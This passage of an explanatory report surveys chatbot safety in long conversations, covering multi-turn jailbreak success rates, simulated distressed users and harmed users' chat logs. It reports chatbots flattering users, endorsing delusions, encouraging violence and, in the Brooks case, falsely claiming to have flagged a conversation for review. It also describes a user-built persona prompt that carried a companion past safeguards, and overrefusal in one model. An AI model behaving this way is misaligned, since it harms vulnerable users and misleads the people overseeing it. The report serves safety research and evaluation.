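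A running total can only go up, so the increase isn't evidence of erosion. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the extra exchanges worked on about 10% of the requests that had not yet succeeded, compared with 14% in the first five exchanges. This doesn't mean that the model had become more resistant, because the easiest requests had already succeeded. Wei and colleagues also found that, on average, about half of an attacker's messages were enough to reproduce the result. At least some long attacks may therefore be searches for a request that works rather than a gradual wearing down of the model.

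These percentages aren't comparable with Cisco's or with those from the three open-weight models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, leaves out comparisons of published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and rules for when to stop. Even among one developer's models, single-turn and multi-turn results don't always rise and fall together. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

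### Worst-case scoring

An average success rate understates the danger from someone who can try again. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra account for this by requiring the model to withstand all n attacks allowed, so if n is 50, failing once counts the same as failing every time.

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

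P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that a single attack fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attacks fail. With p = 2% and n = 50, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A model that withstands 98% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who makes 50 attempts. To keep that person's chance of success below 5%, the developer would have to reduce p to about 0.1%, or one success per thousand attempts.

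An ordinary user who drifts into a dangerous conversation once has a 2% chance of encountering a safety failure, while an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of causing at least one, if the attempts are independent.

A realistic failure rate for a current model under attack, tested without its outer safeguards, is about 2%. On a fixed set of prompts about severe biological threats, GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe help in 1.8% of cases. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in about 90%, but that gap overstates Astra's improvement because the attackers that wrote the prompts had been trying to beat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

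In the multi-turn tests, where the attackers were also new to the model, OpenAI again reports an improvement over earlier models. It warns that GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may owe some of its high scores to refusing too much, including legitimate requests.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures change nothing. Neither is quite true.

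Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, and repeating a hopeless one achieves little. In Song and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini judged that their scripts succeeded against the DeepSeek model 27% of the time on one try. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 79% within five tries and 95% within ten, but the measured rates were 67% and 78%. In the 2% example, suppose that half the attacks each have a 4% chance of success and the other half have none. The average is still 2%, but someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times has about a 44% chance of success, not 64%.

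Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first. People may be especially good at this. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human attackers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had beaten in fewer than 10% of cases. Those defences are now old, but the result is a reason to doubt that a simulated user's success rate is the upper limit for attackers.

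The company running the chatbot can also block an account after a run of suspicious requests or repair the weakness, which lowers p for later attempts. A test that allows 50 attempts without penalty on an unprotected model leaves this out.

A model may still be breakable after many attacks on it have failed. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, reported trying 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreaks on each of four models. The tests were not specifically of long conversations. A combination counted as successful if it unlocked more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a whole field, such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI found 448 successful combinations on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had a 0.2%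 chance of success and the attempts were independent, all 1,500 would still fail about one time in twenty.

Developers therefore search on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of data-centre chip. It tested the model together with its safeguards, and gave its attackers access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI found new ways to get the model to help with hacking and added countermeasures. Four outside companies also searched, with less access, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

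## How do chatbots behave in tests with simulated users in distress?

A chatbot can also give dangerous replies to someone who is ill, deluded or lonely and is not seeking anything prohibited. Testers study this by having a language model play such a person, as Salmani and Lewis did with a hostile user. In an audit of nine chatbots, replies became somewhat worse as these conversations went on. Newer models have mostly done better than older ones, but the gains vary by subject and have sometimes reversed from one version to the next.

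### Thirty kinds of vulnerable user

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, gave each simulated user one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which is a strong fear of being abandoned. Each user also had one of six aims: to hear that a belief was right, to get permission for a risky step such as stopping medication, to be reassured enough to avoid something frightening, to become close to the chatbot, to have it play down their symptoms, or to have it romanticise those symptoms. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations.

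Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. It was told not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so such requests could not explain a bad reply. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for "concerning behavior", and on twelve narrower measures such as flattery and playing along with delusions.

Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with OCD received the least concerning. Chatbots behaved worst when users wanted to romanticise their symptoms or seek closeness, and least badly when users wanted reassurance. The combination of condition and aim also mattered. Replies to users with OCD were generally safe unless the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or was planning something risky.

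Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot and Grok 4 the most concerning. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Both Grok models did about as well as the others when the simulated user had OCD but far worse when the user had mania, so a single safety score would have hidden their main weakness. Sonnet 4.5's result calls for some caution because the same model also played the user. Bias in the judge is less of a worry, since scores from a Claude judge and a GPT judge correlated at 0.9. The judge also separated dangerous conversations from safe ones almost perfectly, but those conversations had been chosen to be clearly one or the other.

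Weilnhammer and colleagues explain the pattern as a loop. For example, someone with OCD asks whether a surface is contaminated, the chatbot says it is fine, and the relief encourages the person to ask again. That reassurance would be kind to most people, but it can keep a compulsion going. The results support part of this explanation, because the same aim led to different risks in users with different vulnerabilities. They can't show that the chatbots made anyone more ill, because the users were simulated.

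The researchers also suggest that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. They infer this from how scores for different harms varied together across conversations. They did not test it by reducing one harm and measuring the effect on the others.

### Change over ten exchanges

The conversations in this audit were short, with a median of eight exchanges and a maximum of ten. On average, concerning behaviour increased as they went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. It increased earlier and more sharply when the user wanted closeness or a romanticised view of their symptoms. Individual conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some worsened just after the first exchange and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered.

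The rise is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. The researchers report a test statistic of F(1, 8060) = 18.77, which can be converted into a share of the variation in scores:

18.77 / (18.77 + 8,060) ≈ 0.2%

A reply's position in the conversation accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in safety, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Differences between kinds of user in how safety changes over the conversation account for roughly another 1%. Someone who knew only that a reply came from the ninth exchange could therefore predict very little about how safe it was.

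The statistic also implies more than 8,060 scores, although the conversations contained only 6,367 exchanges. Ten exchanges in each of 810 conversations would make 8,100, so the researchers may have filled in the missing scores, perhaps by repeating each conversation's last one. A conversation could end early because the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had broken a policy. Repeating the last score would carry those failures into the later averages and could exaggerate the rise. Leaving the missing scores out could hide a rise, because the conversations that lasted would be the ones that had gone well.

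The scores are on a scale from 1 to 10, so they can't be compared with the safe-response rates that Salmani and Lewis measured with a hostile user.

### The model and the product

Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the models through an API, which lets software send text to a model directly. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of access makes a difference.

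The team, based mainly at Princeton University, wrote up tests that began with 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs, delusions of grandeur and homemade physics. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued each conversation as a user searching for answers. The researchers tested every opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges (40 turns) each. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations.

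Two assistants and a judge model graded each reply for four good behaviours (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help) and four bad ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice). They also rated how strong each instance was.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the website was somewhat worse. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results to estimate what ChatGPT's users experience.

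On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered, without being asked, to take the story further by writing a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial to go with it. GPT-5 was less prone to this but still flattered the user nearly once per reply on average, more often than it pushed back.

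The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for good and bad behaviour overall. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

### Suggestions of help early and late

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end.

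GPT-4o's pattern resembles the hotline example in OpenAI's August 2025 statement. The simulated user was not trying to get around any safeguards, so the result is useful evidence that a protective behaviour can fade without an attack, although it comes from only 14 conversations. A chatbot that has just given a helpline number may also have good reason not to repeat it in the next reply. GPT-5 showed the opposite trend, so long conversations don't necessarily cause this decline.

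In another conversation, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to get help. The user said it was calling the 988 crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached the hospital, all while chatting as if in real time. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. Kirgis and colleagues give this as an example of a chatbot's poor grasp of reality, but it equally shows how oddly a simulated user can behave. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated users against real conversations. They also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so the study can't show what happens when ChatGPT retains information about a user from one day to the next.

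### The same name, two months later

Kirgis and colleagues took their conversation openings from SpiralBench, a test of how chatbots handle delusional users. In SpiralBench's results from mid-August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found much more good behaviour than bad from a model with the same name.

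An update may explain this. OpenAI has published scores for two versions of GPT-5, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, on difficult conversations taken from real use. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on mental health, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). The older version was at a disadvantage because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Even so, an audit of the August version would have been a poor guide to the model people were using that autumn.

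### Starting well and recovering

Anthropic uses three tests for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and runs them without the system prompt used on Claude's website. The table shows the share of appropriate responses.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

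The single-message tests check whether a model responds properly to an obvious danger sign, such as a person in crisis asking about methods. In the multi-turn scenarios, the user reveals more as the conversation goes on, and the model has to offer help without being overbearing, refusing too much or giving away too much. The prefilled test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's bad replies.

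Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are less than two points apart on single messages but 55 points apart on the prefilled conversations. A buyer who compared them only on single messages would have missed how much more dangerous Opus 4.1 was in conversations of this kind.

Anthropic considers the prefilled test harder, yet Opus 4.5 did better on it than on the multi-turn scenarios, perhaps because the material or the standards differed. Users chose to share the prefilled conversations through the website's feedback button, so the conversations aren't a random sample. Some of those users may have been trying to get around a refusal.

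A similar prefilled test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had very different results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. This time Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not select ones in which Claude had answered badly. Some may have needed little correction, so a model that did not change course had not necessarily failed.

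The differences between models are easier to interpret because Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. In simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges that each model handled from the beginning, all three scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for flattery and for encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 was therefore much less likely to start flattering a user than to continue once an earlier model had done so. The same problem could arise when someone returns to an old conversation after the company has switched to a new model. The new model would behave better in a fresh chat, but here it would be continuing a conversation in which the earlier model had agreed with the user for months.

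### Claude in 2026

*Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 scored 86% in earlier tests, but Anthropic then changed the grading, so Opus 4.6 was not necessarily worse. The new graders check whether the model refers people to crisis services and handles its role as an AI properly. According to the summary, the updated graders drove the improvement to 94%, so some of it may reflect the change in grading.

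Later models did not improve steadily. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and says it largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt on its website. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, although its answers about making risky activities less dangerous were sometimes too long and detailed. In both short and long tests, the model was again safer with the website's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt.

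This fits the Princeton result for GPT-4o, where the product was safer than the model alone. It also means a small company building a companion app on the API can't rely on the safety record of Claude's website and would have to write and test its own instructions.

### OpenAI's "realistic, yet adversarial" users

OpenAI used to test long conversations mostly with fixed scripts in which the model wrote only the last reply. In its newer dynamic tests, a simulated user responds to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls these users "realistic, yet adversarial". The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

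| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.9% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, had the best mental-health score in the table but the worst self-harm score, 12 points below GPT-5.4. Progress on one of these subjects doesn't guarantee progress on the other. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. It also doesn't break down the results by position in the conversation, so they don't show whether Sol's unsafe replies were spread evenly or concentrated near the end.

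In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models with updated versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for that update, gives results at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use. The new Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, significantly below the 96.7% of the model it replaced. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

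OpenAI said it would investigate the disagreement. The simulated users may put the model in situations that real users seldom create. The live experiment may also have been too small, because such failures are rare and even a large relative increase could be hard to detect.

The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, OpenAI reports.

### Danger that no single message reveals

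OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra separately on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's purpose becomes clear only when the messages are read together. Suppose a man asks how to find a new home for his dog, then asks for help with a will, and later mentions that his sister won't have to worry about him much longer. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they should lead the chatbot to ask how he is.

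OpenAI says Astra made significant gains on every set of these conversations. The company also ran the tests with a safeguard it calls safety context, which collects warning signs from across a user's conversations. Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model could score well on such tests by being too cautious with everyone.

These tests differ from tests with persistent attackers because a longer conversation gives the model more evidence of the user's distress. A model that used this evidence well would respond more safely as the user wrote more. If its rate of safe responses fell instead, the cause might be a failure to connect the messages rather than weakened safeguards.

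Tests with simulated users also don't separate attacks from drift. Someone planning violence may spread a request over several messages to hide its purpose, while a suicidal person may reveal things slowly because they are ashamed. The model's task is much the same in both cases.

### What makes a distressed user "adversarial"?

A test can be designed to make a chatbot fail even when the simulated user is harmless. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users wanted comfort, praise or permission, but the model that played them ran inside Petri, a tool that Anthropic released for finding bad behaviour in AI models. Petri let the model rewind a conversation to try a different message, and insert short pieces of text into the chatbot's replies. These abilities gave the search for failures some of an attacker's advantages, and a person in distress has little reason to use either.

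OpenAI's mental-health tests are adversarial at least in the sense that the company built them around known weaknesses. The system card doesn't include the simulated users' instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether those users ever lie or change their story after a refusal. By contrast, OpenAI describes its separate multi-turn jailbreak test as using "sophisticated attacker strategies".

Tests with difficult simulated users estimate how often a model fails in conversations that the testers selected or steered. They don't show how often real users have such conversations, so their failure rates can't be used as base rates.

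Most of these tests are best treated as tests of drift under unusually hard conditions. They show that a chatbot can fail without a jailbreak when a user only wants agreement. The self-harm tests are harder to classify, because a suicidal character might get past a refusal with a cover story, as Adam Raine allegedly did, and OpenAI would presumably still count the unsafe reply as a self-harm failure. About 14% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the July self-harm test broke OpenAI's policies, but the published results don't show how many of those replies followed a cover story.

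### Comparing hostile and ordinary users directly

None of these studies directly compares hostile and ordinary users by putting both through the same test, with the same subjects, length and judge. Salmani and Lewis tested only hostile users, and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested only vulnerable ones.

OpenAI tests the same models against attackers and with people in distress, using different conversations and scoring, but the changes from one model to the next are still informative. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the mental-health score rose from 82.0% to 99.1%, while OpenAI found the two models similar at resisting multi-turn jailbreaks. A developer can apparently make a model much better with some vulnerable users without making it noticeably harder to jailbreak. OpenAI treats its jailbreak results as a rough guide, so this is only modest evidence that the two problems are separate.

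The grid that Weilnhammer and colleagues designed could be adapted to settle the matter more cleanly. Researchers would need an ordinary user with no vulnerability, and a hostile one who knows about the safeguards and tries to defeat them. Both would have to raise the same subjects at the same points, and the conversations would have to run to a fixed length, whatever the chatbot did. The extra erosion due to hostility by turn n would then be

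[s_h(2) − s_h(n)] − [s_o(2) − s_o(n)]

where s_h is the safe-response rate with the hostile user and s_o the rate with the ordinary one. If the rate fell by 40 points with the hostile user and by 10 points with the ordinary one, hostility would account for 30 points of the fall. A vulnerable user in the same test would show whether distress adds anything like as much.

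## What do the transcripts of harmed users show?

Some people who believe a chatbot harmed them have given researchers their chat histories. Few of these users appear to have been trying to break a safeguard. It is harder to tell whether their chatbots became less safe as the conversations got longer or had flattered them from the start.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such histories. The team, mainly at Stanford University, collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, about unintentional harm from chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few. The team left out logs with no sign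 of delusion, so all 19 users had shown delusional thinking by the team's definition. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, they labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people reading each one. The model's labels matched the majority's 78% of the time.

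The model's mistakes were mostly false matches. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, it found 49 matches where the human readers found 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high, though some codes are much more reliable than others. Each rate in the table is an average across the 19 users, because one of them wrote or received 31% of all the messages.

| Code | Share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages in the check that people confirmed |
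|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The sentience figure looks reliable, and it means that about one in five chatbot messages presented the software as conscious. The grand significance figure could be several times too high.

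Moore and colleagues' main finding is that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic. The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 80%, but they use the lower one in a later summary. Their definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include restating what the user wrote, which a good therapist also does. The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show whether these 19 people received more sycophancy than other GPT-4o users.

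### Romance and longer conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages. Moore and colleagues report that after such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These multiples are ratios of odds, which makes them sound larger than the change in probability. Calculated from the paper's message counts, the chance of a romantic reply rose from about 52% to 89%, and the chance of a sentience claim from about 56% to 83%. The starting rates are high because a few very heavy users had romantic relationships with their chatbots. The comparison is therefore partly between those users and everyone else, as well as between a chatbot's behaviour before and after a declaration of love.

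Conversations also continued for longer after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer.

Moore and colleagues suggest that these topics may keep people talking, or may come up because people are already talking too much. They add that safeguards in these areas may weaken in long conversations. But the study didn't compare a chatbot's early and late behaviour, and a person in love would probably talk longer with any chatbot that responded romantically.

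### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers checked by hand every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after 66% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56%. After about 10%, they encouraged or assisted self-harm. They did worse with violence, discouraging it after 17% of the violent messages and encouraging it after 33%. (The paper's text also gives 17% for encouragement, but its chart and the later summary give 33%.)

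These percentages are not very reliable. The team checked the chatbots' replies less thoroughly than the users' messages, and in the validation sample people confirmed only three of the ten replies the model had flagged as encouraging violence. The percentages are also based on very few users. Only three wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones.

Some individual replies were plainly dangerous, however. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot encouraged him, suggesting that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

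### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, the Canadian whose lawsuit against OpenAI was mentioned earlier. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. The conversation moved on to mathematics and the nature of reality, and ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective.

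*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the episode lasted about three weeks and took up some 300 hours. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the more than one million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. The chatbot also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to alert the US National Security Agency.

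Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and at one point asked whether it was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in a summary of the case for a psychiatry podcast's website, count more than fifty times that ChatGPT assured him the discovery was real.

Brooks remained sceptical after the delusion broke. When he said OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to be escalating the conversation for review. He asked if that was true, and it said it had flagged the conversation manually. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which sent him advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

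Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but hadn't connected their signal to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

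### Did these users try to defeat a safeguard?

Brooks gave ChatGPT dozens of chances to stop, whereas someone attacking a safeguard wants the chatbot to keep going.

Most of the 19 users in the Stanford logs don't look like attackers either. In Moore and colleagues' summaries, the typical case begins with something like career advice, a screenplay or a question about physics. One user, though, had repeated sexual role-play with a chatbot and asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. A reusable prompt refined this way has the form of a jailbreak, even if the user only wants to keep a companion.

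KIOS also interviewed a man it calls James, who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI and tried to hide the plan from the company. He knowingly worked against OpenAI's control of ChatGPT, but only because of a delusion that grew out of his conversations with it. As with Adam Raine's cover story, this deliberate act does not make the whole conversation an attack.

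The logs may contain more user attempts to get around a refusal than the summaries mention. None of the 28 codes covers these attempts, so the study didn't measure how often they happened. A code for "user gives a new reason after a refusal" would be easy to add.

A smaller interview study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), agrees with most of the summaries. Its nine participants said they had been through such an episode. They had often started with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive work on a grand theory. Some became romantically attached to the chatbot, which they hadn't set out to do. The study relies on memory, and people have reason to remember an innocent beginning. The interviews are also not fully independent evidence, because many of the Stanford log donors took part.

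### Who introduced the false belief?

In Brooks's own account, ChatGPT introduced the ideas that led to his delusion. In the Stanford logs, such ideas came from either the chatbot or the user. One user came to believe he could see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot invented a theory that the two then developed together. But a third user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, and others brought their own ideas for inventions, which the chatbot praised.

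Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed the same 19 logs with a statistical model that uses both sides' earlier messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The model predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages. This counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have developed the same way without them.

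A delusional message from the user sharply raised the chance of a delusional reply, but this influence faded within a reply or two. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Users therefore tended to set off sudden rises in delusional talk, and the chatbots tended to keep it going.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation. A user who was becoming manic for other reasons might produce a similar pattern. An experiment would settle the question, but it would be unethical to try to make volunteers delusional.

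### Did the chatbots get worse?

A chatbot that agrees with everything from its first reply hasn't eroded, but the user's false belief can still grow with every exchange.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a great discovery. They treat each reassurance from a chatbot as weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely if the discovery is real as if it isn't. After fifty reassurances, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and the person is now about 90% sure. The chatbot has behaved the same way all fifty times. The person was wrong to count the reassurances as evidence, because the chatbot would have given them whether or not the discovery was real.

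More careful reasoning doesn't necessarily protect the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into a delusion, even when it stated only true facts, by choosing those that supported the user's suspicion.

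Brooks's case looks more like this than like erosion. If the classifier figures represent the whole episode, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement. Even if all the exceptions came at the beginning, constant agreement would have started within the first 15% of its messages. But agreement is harmless when the user is right about pi, so we can't tell from the figures when the replies became dangerous.

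The Stanford logs contain better evidence of change. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a typical chatbot in the sample had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when neither side had yet done so. The rate over all messages was 28.6%. The chatbots' own earlier endorsements had the largest accumulated influence on their later replies, and once this influence was high, it tended to stay high for many replies.

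The increase could be due to erosion, but the topics of conversation also changed. The rate may have been low at the start only because the user hadn't yet written anything delusional for the chatbot to endorse.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking a delusional message from late in a log and sending it to the same model twice, once with the full history and once in a fresh chat. If the model challenged the claim only in the fresh chat, the earlier conversation had made it less safe. If it endorsed the claim both times, it had been unsafe from the start. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

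Brooks ran a rough version of this test himself when he took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they were impossible. ChatGPT stated that none of it was real only after he confronted it. He had changed both the model and the conversation history, so either could explain the different answer.

Replies can also go from unsafe to safe. Nolan describes the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder. Police shot him dead in April 2025, on the same day he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, and only later ones urged him to get help.

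Erosion within one conversation may also be the wrong thing to measure for some of these users. The 19 logs contain 4,761 conversations, half of which had 14 messages or fewer. Many episodes ran across hundreds of separate chats. The user with the reusable text carried the chatbot's persona into each new chat, so starting again did not restore the model's original behaviour.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

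The researchers selected these people because something had gone wrong, so the 19 logs are a good guide to how such failures unfold, but they can't be used to estimate whether chatbots harm one user in a thousand or one in ten million. Chandra and colleagues note that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, but that count doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people had similar conversations and were fine.

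Clinics provide a different sample, which doesn't match the news coverage. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading news reports about "AI psychosis", but says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came. He also warns that press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers at another large medical centre did find cases, 61% of which involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Clinical samples also miss people like Brooks, who recover without being admitted.

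The way these users came forward matters even more for comparing attacks with drift. A survey about unintentional harm attracts people who feel a chatbot misled them. A fraudster who talked a chatbot into writing a scam message got what he wanted and has no reason to donate the transcript, so attackers would be almost absent from these samples even if they caused most unsafe replies. A sample of ordinary use, such as the 1.5 million conversations Anthropic studied, doesn't depend on who decides to complain.

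## Do attacks and drift work through the same mechanism?

Attacks and drift seem to share part of a mechanism. In three open-weight models, internal activity moved away from the model's usual assistant character both in jailbreaks that assigned it a new character and in emotional conversations with no jailbreak. In two of those models, the same intervention improved replies in both situations. Conversation length alone explains little of either problem. Researchers have not settled whether the effect builds up over a conversation or depends mostly on the latest message.

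### Four candidate mechanisms

A model may stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so that one concession makes another more likely. Salmani and Lewis lean towards this explanation for their simulated attacks.

The model may also leave its assistant persona, the helpful and cautious character its developer trained it to play. If its safe behavior depends mainly on that persona, the behavior may weaken when the model adopts another.

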